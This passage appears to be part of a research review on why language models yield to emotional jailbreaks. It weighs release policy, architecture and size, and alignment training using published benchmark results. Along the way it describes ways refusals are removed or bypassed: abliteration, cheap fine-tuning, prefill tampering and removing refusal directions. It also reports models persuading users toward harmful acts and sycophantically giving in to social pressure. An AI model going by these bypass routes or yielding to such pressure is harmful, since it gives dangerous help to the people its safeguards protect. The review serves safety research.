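Monitoring could help by limiting how many times an attacker can try, an effect that most experiments don't measure. If an emotional prompt succeeds 2% of the time and the tries are independent, an attacker who makes 50 tries has a 64% chance of at least one success. If the provider closes the account after five tries, the chance is about 10%. A provider can't impose this limit on someone who runs the model at home. Kuznetsov and colleagues took only one reply for each combination of request and text, so their results don't measure this advantage.

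A provider can also fix a weakness for every user at once, whereas old copies of a downloaded model stay in circulation. New releases don't always bring a fix either. *Security Stress Test*, from the safety research organisation FAR.AI, reports that a jailbreak shared on social media for the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.2 worked unchanged on the later DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

### Control over weights and output

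The largest differences between open-weight and proprietary models come from what users can do to the weights. Tech Against Terrorism, a British nonprofit, tested more than 130 models on hundreds of requests that a terrorist planning an attack might make. The Express Tribune's *3 in 5 AI models fail terrorism safety tests* (2026) reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 out of 100 as released and about 3 after "abliteration", a modification that removes a model's ability to refuse.

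Modified models are easy to find. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reported that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, listed over 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. Tech Against Terrorism later counted more than 29,000 repositories there that advertised uncensored or unprotected models, a broader category. Wright (2026), in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*, describes a Palo Alto startup that also sells a modified model, a version of GLM-5.3 with many of its safeguards removed. GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

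None of this explains emotional jailbreaks, since someone who has removed a model's refusals doesn't need an emotional prompt. Anyone who runs the weights can also control part of the model's output. Some other attacks require that control, but emotional prompts don't.

Modified models can also distort comparisons. Three in five models failed the Tech Against Terrorism test, but the sample included abliterated models, all of which failed. The test was also strict. Fichten (2026), in *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, explains that a model failed if it scored under 90 or gave even one full and detailed answer on a mass-casualty topic. Some prompts opened by stating that the user was a terrorist who intended mass harm, which is the opposite of an appeal to sympathy. Llama 3.1 8B's score of 97 shows that an unmodified open-weight model can refuse such requests nearly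 every time, but the same model had the highest failure rate in the stress experiment.

Keeping weights private doesn't always prevent users from changing them, because some providers sell fine-tuning as a service. *Guardrails Under Test*, an article on Tech Against Terrorism's earlier pilot, cites a case in which fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, for a few dollars, removed the safety behaviour from a commercial model. The provider can at least inspect the training examples and withdraw the service, which the developer of a downloaded model cannot do.

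### Whether developers who publish weights invest less in safety

Releasing a model's weights gives developers reasons both for and against investing in safety training. A developer who can't patch a model after release has good reason to make its refusals robust beforehand. But *Guardrails Under Test* notes that people have stripped large open-weight models of their safeguards within days of release, and a developer who expects that may see little point in expensive safety training. None of the comparisons below measures what developers spent, so they provide only indirect evidence about these incentives.

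This route also leads back to alignment training. If a developer trains refusals less thoroughly because it plans to publish the weights, the training is the direct cause of the model's weakness and release policy is a reason behind it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by a British and an American government institute, found that the safeguards of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, failed to stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. The assessment appeared on July 23, 2026, four days before Moonshot published the weights, so publication can't have caused the failure, though the plan to publish might have influenced the training. The tasks were technical exercises, not emotional appeals, and the institutes tested the US models with service-side safeguards disabled, so the report doesn't provide a comparison of refusals.

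### Tests of open-weight and proprietary models

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US organisation that fights antisemitism, sent ten prompts to 17 open-weight models, ten times each, and compared the replies with those of two proprietary OpenAI models. The prompts included requests for antisemitic arguments, instructions for making explosives, and the addresses of synagogues and nearby gun shops. ADL's *The Safety Divide* combines three measures into a "guardrail score", reported here out of 100.

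| Model | Access | Guardrail score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-20b | Open-weight | 99 |
| GPT-4o | Proprietary | 94 |
| Phi-4 | Open-weight | 84 |
| GPT-5 | Proprietary | 75 |
| Gemma-3 | Open-weight | 57 |

ADL left OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b out of most of its results because the model refused nearly everything. Of the remaining open-weight models, it ranked Phi-4 best and Gemma-3 worst. GPT-4o beat all of them, which fits the release-policy view, but that view doesn't explain why GPT-5 did worse than Phi-4.

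The scoring accounts for some of this. On a scale from 0 to 1, ADL's formula is

$$\text{score} = W_R R + W_E(1-E) + (1-W_R-W_E)(1-H),$$

where $R$ is the share of replies with phrases typical of refusals, $E$ the share with evasive phrases such as "for educational purposes only", and $H$ the share with harmful content. The weights $W_R$ and $W_E$ vary by prompt. GPT-4o refused 82% of the time, evaded 1% of the time and produced no harmful content, so its score of 0.94 implies an average $W_R$ of about a third. A model that answered every prompt harmlessly, with no refusals, would therefore get only about 67 out of 100.

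This penalises GPT-5, which OpenAI trained to give safe partial answers where it can. ADL recorded harmful content in 26% of GPT-5's replies, but it detected that content by searching for words such as "weapon" and "racist", with some human review. A reply that explained why a stereotype is racist could be misclassified as harmful. ADL cautions that GPT-5's lower score may not mean its answers were worse. The sample also included very small models, one with 1.5 billion parameters, and ADL doesn't report the system prompts or safety settings it used. Some prompts came with a pretext, such as research for a report, but ADL describes none as emotional.

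Government tests found a much larger gap, but they compared Chinese models with American ones. In 2025 CAISI sent overtly malicious requests to DeepSeek's R1-0528 using a common jailbreaking technique. The model responded to 94% of them, against 8% for the US reference models, according to NIST, the US standards institute that houses CAISI. The four US models in the evaluation included gpt-oss, which is open-weight, as TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* points out. The test therefore doesn't isolate the effect of publishing weights, and the gap may have more to do with how DeepSeek trained its models. CAISI also used a general jailbreak, and there is no separate figure for emotional prompts.

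The results of CAISI's 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, an earlier open-weight model from Z.ai, are more mixed. CAISI wrote 30 clearly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks and tried 30 public jailbreaks to find the most effective one for each model. Even with the best jailbreak, GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests, and the jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed. CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own servers with no added filters, so these refusals came from the model itself.

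GLM-5.2 did much worse on other tasks. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the US models, and it never refused in ten long exercises in writing software exploits. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that GLM-5.2 also refused none of the nonprofit SaferAI's offensive cyber or biology tasks, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test. The results are compatible if GLM-5.2 learned to recognise openly stated malice better than dangerous work presented as a technical task, which would be a gap in what it learned to refuse.

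CAISI tested the US models with their service-side safeguards on and the Chinese models without any, so its comparison reflects what a user would meet in practice. The comparison doesn't show how much of the biology gap comes from the missing filters and how much from the model's own training. CAISI reports no separate test of emotional framing. One of the 30 public jailbreaks, which it doesn't list, might have included an emotional appeal, but nobody could isolate its effect from the published results.

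Tech Against Terrorism's pilot is the closest to a direct test of whether access predicts safety. It graded nearly 2,500 replies from 23 open-weight and four proprietary models, each to a single request with no jailbreak. Claude and the open-weight Falcon3 ranked safest, with MiniMax close behind. *Guardrails Under Test* concludes that "open against closed is not the fault line". Four proprietary models are too few to estimate an average difference between the two groups, but Falcon3's ranking shows that an open-weight model can match a leading proprietary one on these requests.

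The pilot also varied the user's stated reason while keeping the technical content the same. The models complied with 17% of requests when the user declared a harmful purpose and with 42% when the user claimed to be a researcher. That is an odds ratio of about 3.5, roughly twice the 1.67 that Kuznetsov and colleagues found for stress, though the models and requests differed. None of the three framings was emotional, but some of what looks like an effect of emotion in emotional rewriting may likewise come from a change in apparent intent.

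### How much proprietary models differ

Proprietary models behave differently from one another in FAR.AI's persuasion tests, though they should behave fairly alike if release policy were the main cause. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) introduced the Attempt to Persuade Eval, which measures whether a model will try to talk a simulated user into a belief or an action. The topics range from harmless ones, such as whether cake is better than pie, to recruitment for terrorism. Leading models refuse almost every direct request for help with a serious crime, but many will try to persuade someone else to commit one.

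*Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on three newer proprietary models. Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request on topics that nearly everyone agrees are harmful, including mass murder and human trafficking. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 complied with fewer than 10%. All three models have private weights, so that can't explain the gap, but the providers' filters may differ, which could account for part of it.

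The open-weight models in the original test were not noticeably worse than the proprietary ones. Of the twelve models from five providers that FAR.AI tested in August 2025, only Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o-mini complied more often than Gemini 3 Pro, and both are proprietary. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* reports that the open-weight Llama 3.1 8B and the Claude models were among the models that refused to argue for some controversial claims and conspiracy theories. Claude 4 Opus still attempted persuasion in around 30% of the most ethically fraught cases, so Claude's low rate on the later test was a fairly recent improvement.

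The persuasion test contains a small emotional element, an instruction to persuade "as if your life depends on it". When Kowal and colleagues removed this line and a sentence describing the exercise as a research study, Gemini 3 Pro still complied 75% of the time. Because they removed both at once, the drop can't be attributed to the emotional line, but most of the compliance didn't depend on it.

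Meincke and colleagues tested emotional and social appeals more directly, also using only proprietary models. Across 126,000 conversations with Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, they found that classic principles of persuasion raised compliance with objectionable requests. Private weights and whatever filters the providers were running did not prevent the effect.

Gemini 3 Pro's behaviour also varied greatly with its reasoning setting. It attempted harmful persuasion about 90% of the time on "low", which has the model reason less before it answers, and about 25% of the time on "high". GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 stayed near zero on both settings. Gemini 3 Pro's change occurred within one product under one release policy, and it was larger than most of the differences that people attribute to open weights.

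Kowal and colleagues tested successive versions of Google's Gemini Pro, from the first 2.5 preview to Gemini 3 Pro, and found large swings in harmful persuasion with no overall trend towards refusal. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied with 35% of the requests on the same topics, far fewer than Gemini 3 Pro. Providers can replace a hosted model for every user, which is an advantage over publishing the weights, but the new model may be less likely to refuse harmful requests.

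## The case that architecture and size decide

Release policy can't explain the gap between Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 in harmful persuasion, but perhaps the network itself does. Some architectures might make refusals easier to overcome, and a large model might infer a user's intent better than a small one.

Researchers have mostly tested these ideas with other kinds of jailbreak. Of the studies below, only the ten-model stress experiment isolated the effect of emotional prompts. The others are evidence about refusals in general.

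### How design and size could matter

The argument from design is easiest to see in mixture-of-experts models. In each layer, a component called the router scores the available sub-networks, or experts, and sends each token to the few with the highest scores. Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, write the combined output for a token with internal representation $x$ as

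$$y = \sum_{e \,\in\, \text{top-}k} p_e \,\mathrm{FFN}_e(x),$$

where $\mathrm{FFN}_e$ is expert $e$ and $p_e$ is the weight that the router gives it. If a few experts did most of the work of refusing, a prompt whose wording sent its tokens elsewhere might get past them. A dense model, which has no router, has no equivalent weakness. Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, cites an experiment in which switching off 12 experts in a Qwen3 model cut refusals by 22%. But that experiment disabled the experts directly, and doesn't show that emotional wording changes which experts a model uses.

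Whether a model uses attention might matter too. State-space models such as Mamba replace attention with a memory that the model updates as it reads. *CLASP* (2026) describes attacks that poison this memory, a vulnerability that pure transformers don't share. This is the clearest sign that architecture alone can create a weakness, though only to one specialised attack.

Greater size could make a model more or less vulnerable. A larger model may be better at recognising a harmful aim behind a sympathetic story, but also better at following the story. Wei and colleagues found an example of greater ability increasing vulnerability when GPT-4 answered encoded requests that GPT-3.5 Turbo couldn't read.

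Papers often use "architecture" to mean only "which model". Kuznetsov and colleagues use it this way in their conclusion from the stress experiment. The five open-weight models they tested are all dense transformers, so the choice between dense and mixture-of-experts layers can't explain the differences between them. *JailBound* (2026) names architecture as one influence on a pattern found by comparing sizes within model families. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) refers to "reasoning architecture", but reasoning before answering is usually a result of training. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, for example, comes in reasoning and ordinary versions built from the same base model.

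### A comparison of 32 models

In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) make the broadest attempt to separate these factors. They tested 32 open-weight models from 13 families, ranging from 3 to 235 billion parameters, on about 22,000 prompts from five datasets: AdvBench, HarmBench, XSTest, SORRY-Bench and StrongREJECT. Together, the last two include 56 jailbreak techniques. A safety classifier, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, classified each reply nine times, and the researchers used the majority result. For models that reason before they answer, a reply counted as unsafe if either the reasoning or the final answer was unsafe.

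Majority voting removes much of the judge's random error, but it can't remove a consistent bias. Li and colleagues acknowledge one such bias in the classifier, which sometimes flags reasoning that discusses a harmful request before refusing it.

They also tested text that imitates a model eagerly planning the harmful task. This text raised the average ASR by only 3 to 5 percentage points when placed at the end of the user's prompt, but by 35 to 41 points when placed at the start of the model's own reply, as if the model had already begun to comply.

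The paper's overall ranking is a poor guide to which models would comply with a distressed user's harmful request, because it averages each model's worst results across the five datasets. Those results usually came from tampering with the start of the model's reply, which someone who only writes an emotional prompt doesn't do. ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B ranks among the most vulnerable models, but in one test its attack success rate was 0.6% without the tampering and 96.5% with it.

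The three safest models were OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b and the reasoning version of Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B. All three are mixture-of-experts models that reason before answering, so the ranking doesn't show whether the design or the reasoning explains their safety. Safety training is a third possibility. According to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b to reason explicitly about written safety policies.

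Other results in the same study count against a simple advantage for mixture-of-experts models. Google's Gemma-3-27B, which is dense and has no separate reasoning stage, was also among the five safest models. The ordinary version of Qwen3-Next did worse than Gemma-3-27B, Gemma-3-12B and Ministral-3-14B, all dense, although it shares a base model with one of the three safest models. Li and colleagues conclude that the effect of the mixture-of-experts design remains unclear, which seems right. Their sample also included models with different types of attention, but they report no separate comparison of those.

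The study found no general relationship between model size and safety. Larger Gemma models were safer, but larger models in the gpt-oss, Qwen, Llama and distilled DeepSeek families were less safe. The trends for Gemma, Llama and gpt-oss are each based on only two models.

The paper's main conclusion is that reasoning and training matter more than scale and architecture. The evidence on reasoning is mixed, and reasoning helped mainly when an attacker wrote the start of the reply. Under the strongest version of that attack, gpt-oss-120b gave no harmful replies on AdvBench when it reasoned first, but 35.2% of its replies were harmful when the attack made it skip the reasoning. With ordinary prompts, models whose reasoning could be switched on and off were usually less safe with it on. The next table gives attack success rates (ASRs) on SORRY-Bench without the added planning text.

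| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on, final answer only | Reasoning on, answer or reasoning unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.8% | 11.5% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.0% | 13.3% | 21.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.5% | 9.3% | 15.4% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 14.9% | 9.1% | 12.3% |
| Average | 9.3% | 10.8% | 16.3% |

Reasoning appears to raise the average attack success rate (ASR) by 7 points, but by only 1.5 points when counting only final answers. Most of the apparent increase therefore comes from the intermediate reasoning, where the judge is also least reliable. All three Qwen3 models gave harmful final answers more often with reasoning on, while GLM-4.5-Air did so less often. Gemini 3 Pro also improved with more reasoning in Kowal and colleagues' persuasion test. Whether reasoning helps probably depends on what the developer trained the model to reason about.

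The conclusion about training has better support. Li and colleagues didn't estimate how much of the variation each factor explains, so "matter more" is a judgement based on many comparisons. The most informative ones keep the network the same.

### The same network with different training

Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B in April 2025 and a retrained reasoning version with the same architecture and size in July. On SORRY-Bench, with the planning text at the end of the prompt, the original gave harmful final answers 10.2% of the time and the newer version 1.6%. Neither architecture nor size can account for this difference (an odds ratio of about 0.14).

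DeepSeek's distilled models show a change in the other direction. DeepSeek fine-tuned existing Llama and Qwen models on text written by its large reasoning model, R1. This is a form of distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* reports that two of them were trained on about 800,000 such samples, with no reinforcement learning and no documented safety training. The models kept their original architecture and size.

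The clearest case is Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to refuse. On AdvBench, with the planning text at the end of the prompt, its attack success rate was 7.9% before distillation and 58.6% afterwards. The odds ratio is about 16.5, ten times that for stressful stories in the ten-model experiment. The two ratios come from different tests, so the comparison is rough, but fine-tuning can evidently weaken refusals much more than those stories did. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) also reports that a distilled R1 model was less safe than the model it was fine-tuned from in every safety test.

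The loss of safety wasn't uniform, though Li and colleagues describe it as systematic. The distilled version of Qwen3-8B gave harmful final answers 7.5% of the time when the planning text came at the end of SORRY-Bench prompts, compared with 12.6% for Qwen3-8B itself. When the text came at the start of the reply, the distilled version did worse, at 22.5% against 17.8%. Some of the other distilled models came from base models without instruction training, which would have refused few harmful requests even before distillation.

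Further training can reverse the damage. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) reports that additional safety training made the distilled models safer than the models DeepSeek had started from, with no notable loss of reasoning ability. Refusals therefore weakened and recovered with no change in architecture or size. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) offers a looser comparison, reporting some evidence that R1 is substantially less safe than DeepSeek-V3, which has the same design and the same 671 billion parameters.

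Much smaller models show similar changes. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of MiniCPM-2B, one with an extra stage of training on people's preferences. The extra stage raised the average ASR across the attacks tested from 42% to 61%, and the ASR of persuasive rewriting from 39% to 50%.

Training can change refusals a great deal while the architecture stays fixed, but architecture may also have an effect. Testing for one requires models with different designs and similar training.

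### Different designs with similar training

*PsychoSafe* (Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to such a test. It compares two models from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family on the same 403 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench, first in their plain form and then in 19 reworded forms. One model is dense, with 27 billion parameters. The other is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token.

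| Form of request | Dense 27B | Mixture-of-experts 35B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 17.1% | 17.9% |
| Average of 19 rewordings | 25.4% | 26.9% |
| Logical appeal | 59.3% | 59.6% |
| Misrepresentation | 49.4% | 50.9% |
| Evidence-based persuasion | 45.2% | 43.9% |
| Caesar cipher | 4.7% | 12.9% |

The two models complied almost equally often, even though the dense model uses about nine times as many parameters per token. Persuasion worked far better than plain wording on both. With 403 requests, the difference between the models for logical appeals has a margin of error of roughly 7 points, so a large effect of design is unlikely for this pair, but the test could have missed a modest one.

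The exception was the Caesar cipher, a simple letter-substitution code, which worked much better on the mixture-of-experts model. This may be because that model was better at decoding the requests, but Barmina and colleagues didn't establish the cause.

The researchers then fine-tuned both models on supportive refusals, and compliance on SORRY-Bench fell to almost zero in each. On a separate set of unsafe requests from XSTest, however, the refusal rate also fell, from 59% to 17% for the dense model and from 60% to 19% for the other. On both tests, training moved the two designs in the same direction by similar amounts.

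This comparison is limited because Alibaba may not have trained the two models identically, although they belong to the same generation. Also, none of the 19 rewordings was an emotional appeal. The five persuasive ones relied on logic, evidence, authority, expert endorsement and misrepresentation.

Comparisons across developers show that a mixture-of-experts architecture predicts little about a model's vulnerability to jailbreaks. When Pal put harmful requests inside published jailbreak templates, the requests succeeded 41% of the time on Mixtral-8x7B and 12% of the time on DeepSeek-V3. Both are mixture-of-experts models, but they differ greatly in size, age and training.

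Research on the internal workings of mixture-of-experts models partly supports the idea that experts matter for refusal. Marbut and colleagues weakened refusals in three such models by changing their activations. Changing the output of one well-chosen expert achieved, on average, 78% of the effect of changing a whole layer. But the experts that the router used most distinctively for harmful prompts were not reliably the ones that mattered. The researchers conclude that refusal is spread unevenly across the network and has no single mechanism.

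One of their three models, gpt-oss-20b, gave a partly conflicting result in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026). Removing a single direction from the model's activations overturned only 4% of refusals on new requests. Removing a different direction eliminated 88%, but only by making the output incoherent. The two studies used different requests and chose their directions differently, which may explain the conflict. Until someone resolves it, there is little basis for claiming that mixture-of-experts models refuse in a characteristic way.

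Evidence suggests that models with and without attention handle refusal similarly. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) compared transformers with a state-space model, a recurrent model and a hybrid. They trained a simple detector to recognise harmful requests from a transformer's activations, then rotated those activations to match those of the state-space model Falcon-Mamba. The detector worked almost as well on Falcon-Mamba as one trained on that model directly. They also mapped the transformer's refusal direction onto Falcon-Mamba in a similar way. When they removed that direction, Falcon-Mamba answered requests it would otherwise have refused. Removing a random direction had much less effect.

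Very different networks seem to learn much the same distinction between requests to answer and requests to refuse, although the transfer was weaker for the recurrent model and the best place to read the signal varied with the design. Bosco and Srinivasan's result makes it less plausible that refusal works in a fundamentally different way in each design, but it doesn't show that the designs are equally hard to jailbreak.

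### Larger and smaller models

The strongest evidence for size comes from Pal, who tested twelve models on 400 harmful requests, each given both in plain form and inside jailbreak templates. The results below are for the two families with three sizes each, and the odds ratio compares the templates with the plain requests.

| Model | Plain | In a template | Change in points | Odds ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
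| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 11.8% | 70.8% | +59.0 | 18.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.8% | 51.2% | +42.4 | 10.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.8% | 12.6% | +10.8 | 7.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.0% | 65.6% | +49.6 | 10.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10.6% | 53.8% | +43.2 | 9.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 3.4% | 17.4% | +14.0 | 6.0 |

The larger models were jailbroken far less often. The difference in odds ratios is smaller and depends on the judge's accuracy. If the judge caught 90% of successful jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 1% of failed ones, the average shift in log odds would be almost the same for the small and large models in the full sample. In the stress experiment too, the models differed more clearly in how often they failed than in how much an added pressure multiplied their odds of failure.

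Size may not fully explain even the difference in levels. Pal ran the models under 8 billion parameters locally in compressed form and the larger ones through hosted services, with different settings for generating text. The Llama models also came from two generations. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, had an ASR of 25.4% in the templates, less than half that of the similarly sized Llama-3.2-3B. However, this difference depends largely on how the judge treated incoherent replies.

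Models in the same family can differ in training as well as size. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* explains that Alibaba trained Qwen3-8B by distilling it from the much larger Qwen3-235B-A22B. The smaller model didn't go through the reinforcement learning stages used for the larger one. Any difference in refusals between them could come from training rather than size.

Wang and colleagues tested 59 small models, from 135 million to 5 billion parameters, with twelve attack methods. Size had almost no correlation with average attack success rate ($\rho = +0.11$). For two of the more elaborate attacks, larger models tended to be more vulnerable, with correlations of +0.44 and +0.50. The researchers suggest that the larger models understood those prompts better.

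Their results also show that a low ASR doesn't always mean good judgement. Gemma-3-270M, one of the smallest models, had the lowest average ASR, at 20%, and two elaborate attacks never succeeded against it, probably because it couldn't follow them. Some models that seemed to resist complex attacks gave replies that had little to do with the request.

Results for persuasive rewriting varied by model family. In Llama-3.2, the attack success rate rose from 36% at 1 billion parameters to 44% at 3 billion. In Qwen3, it fell from 44% at 0.6 billion parameters to 31% at 4 billion, and was 34% at 14 billion. Wang and colleagues don't report emotional appeals separately.

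General ability may matter more than the number of parameters. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) had language models write and revise jailbreaks against 29 target models, in more than 600 attacker-target pairings. They measured ability with MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Attack success fell as the target's score rose, and fell fastest once the target outscored the attacker. Some of the attacks used persuasion, but the paper doesn't report results for emotional appeals separately.

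The fitted curve explained 83% of the variation in the targets' vulnerability, but only after Panfilov and colleagues excluded four early Llama models. Those four were much harder to jailbreak than their scores predicted, which the researchers attribute to heavy safety tuning. Capability therefore seems to predict resistance best among models with similar safety training, and unusually thorough safety training can outweigh capability.

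Other studies found no simple relationship between size and vulnerability. In *JailBound*, the most vulnerable model in each of the Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 and Gemma series was mid-sized, at 14, 9 and 12 billion parameters respectively. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) found that larger models tended to be safer, but with only seven models the trend wasn't statistically significant ($\rho = -0.64$, p = 0.12). In that study, attacks succeeded 62.0% of the time against Mistral-7B but only 18.4% of the time against Llama-3.1-8B, though the two models are similar in size.

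Some differences between models may come from chance. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that models trained with the same recipe can have different weaknesses, and that they differed about as much at 150 million, 300 million and 1 billion parameters. A gap between two models on one type of jailbreak therefore needn't come from their size, design or intended training.

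Findings on size also conflict in studies of persuasion that don't involve harmful requests. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* cites earlier work in which larger models were harder to persuade. But *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025), which tested whether persuasive language could inflate the marks models gave as graders, found Llama-3.1-70B easier to sway than Llama-3.1-8B, and GPT-4o easier than GPT-4o mini. Awarding a generous mark is a different failure from giving dangerous help, so neither result is strong evidence about emotional jailbreaks.

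The stress experiment did test emotional prompts, and its open-weight models allow a small test of whether size matters. The two largest, Phi-4 with 14 billion parameters and Gemma-3-12B, had the lowest odds ratios under stress. This fits the idea that larger models resist emotional prompts better, but there are only five models and the intervals overlap widely. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B are both dense transformers with about 8 billion parameters. After neutral text, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful help about five times as often as Qwen3-8B, but stress multiplied the odds of harmful help by a larger factor for Qwen3-8B. Neither size nor the use of dense or mixture-of-experts layers can explain those differences.

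## The case that alignment training decides, for better or worse

Retraining can weaken or restore a model's refusals without changing its architecture, but the comparisons that showed this didn't use emotional prompts. People who attribute emotional jailbreaks to alignment training also mean two different things by it.

Alignment training should protect a model that has learned to refuse frightened or pleading users, but a model that practised only on plain requests might give in when the wording is emotional, which would be a case of mismatched generalization. Alignment training could also make a model more vulnerable through a form of competing objectives, if training for warmth, agreeableness and helpfulness teaches it to please people and so to give in to a distressed user. Both could be true of the same model, but the first problem calls for more refusal examples with emotional wording,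 and the second for less training towards warmth.

### Three ways to teach refusal

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model writes several replies to a prompt and people choose the one they prefer. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict those choices by giving each reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. In the usual form, the probability that people prefer reply $a$ to reply $b$ is

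$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,a)-r(x,b))}}.$$

The developer then trains the chat model to write replies that score highly. The model learns to refuse only because raters preferred refusals for some prompts, and it has to generalise to situations that the raters rarely saw. If they saw many distressed users with harmless requests and few with harmful ones, they will mostly have rewarded comfort and help. Distress in a prompt should then make the model more likely to help with a harmful request. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026) cites earlier findings that models trained on human preferences systematically agree with users. Raters may also unintentionally reward warmth over correctness, as *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) suggests.

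Constitutional AI replaces many of these human judgements with written principles. The model drafts a reply, criticises it against a principle and rewrites it, and the developer trains the model on the rewritten replies. A model can also use the principles to choose between pairs of replies. A principle against helping with violence applies whatever the user's tone, so this method should cope better with emotional requests than training on raters' preferences. It could still fail if the principles also require compassion and don't specify which takes priority. It also depends on which prompts the training covers, because the model learns from applying the principles to those prompts.

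A third method trains the model to reason about a written safety policy before it answers, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-20b. This reasoning can separate the user's fear from the question of whether the policy allows the request. The model should therefore resist emotional prompts when the harmful aim is still visible. It would be less reliable if the emotion made the aim look innocent, or if its reasoning treated distress as grounds for an exception.

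These predictions are hard to test on released models. Ibrahim and colleagues describe the exact training of commercial models as opaque, and developers often combine several methods. Developers have published some of their aims. OpenAI asks for empathy in its 2025 Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, and Anthropic has written of a "warm relationship" between its models and users. But these statements don't show how many distressed users appear in the training data or what replies the model learned to give them. Researchers also can't infer the method from a model's behaviour, because all three could produce a model that refuses tearful requests. The OLMo models are a partial exception because their instruction data are public. Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) could search those data for *When Style Breaks Safety*, but not the data behind most of the other models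 they tested.

### The social-compliance hypothesis

In *Breaking Minds, Breaking Systems*, Liu and Lin (2025) make an ambitious case that alignment training makes models more vulnerable. They argue that models learn from human text how people yield to authority, group pressure and manipulation, and that alignment training then rewards models for behaving like sociable people. In their account, this over-optimises models for social compliance, which can outweigh their tendency to refuse.

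To test this, Liu and Lin had GPT-4o converse with five other models. It first asked harmless questions to estimate the target's personality on the Big Five, a standard set of traits that includes agreeableness and neuroticism. It then chose a form of social pressure to suit the most pronounced trait and applied it over several turns. Using 100 harmful requests and GPT-4 as the judge, Liu and Lin report a mean attack success rate of 88.1%, but their five published rates, from 77.7% for Gemini 2 Flash to 96.8% for DeepSeek-V3, average 89.9%. Each request had several chances to succeed because the attack ended as soon as any reply counted as harmful.

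These models clearly give way to sustained pressure, but the experiment provides much less evidence about why. An older method, which rewrites a request persuasively and ignores the target's personality, averaged 85.7% success on the same models, so matching the pressure to a personality added only about four points. Liu and Lin report that success fell to about 53% when they removed the personality step from their own attack, but the older method succeeded far more often without one.

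They came closest to varying agreeableness when they instructed models to play different characters. The next table gives results for GPT-4o-mini as a "Sycophant", who is agreeable and anxious, and as a "Machiavellian", who is neither accommodating nor easily moved.

| Attack on GPT-4o-mini | Machiavellian | Sycophant | Odds ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pressure matched to personality | 85.1% | 96.5% | 4.8 |
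| Persuasive rewriting | 77.5% | 95.1% | 5.6 |
| Automated search for effective wording | 35.2% | 45.2% | 1.5 |

The sycophantic role helped even the automated search, which doesn't depend on social pressure, so part of the effect is probably a general increase in compliance. The odds ratios for the two social attacks are much larger, so an agreeable character does seem especially open to persuasion, which gives the hypothesis some support. But the character came from a prompt and the model's alignment training was the same throughout, so Liu and Lin could only infer the role of alignment training. The four defences they tried also worked through the prompt, and none cut the average ASR by more than about seven points.

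### Reasoning models that notice the danger

*The Emotional Baby Is Truly Deadly* (Xun, Jia and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar claim about models that accept images and reason before they answer. It proposes that models tuned to serve people become prone to "emotional flattery" while reasoning, and so help an emotional user even after recognising a risk. The paper appeared in the proceedings of AAAI, an AI conference, in March 2026.

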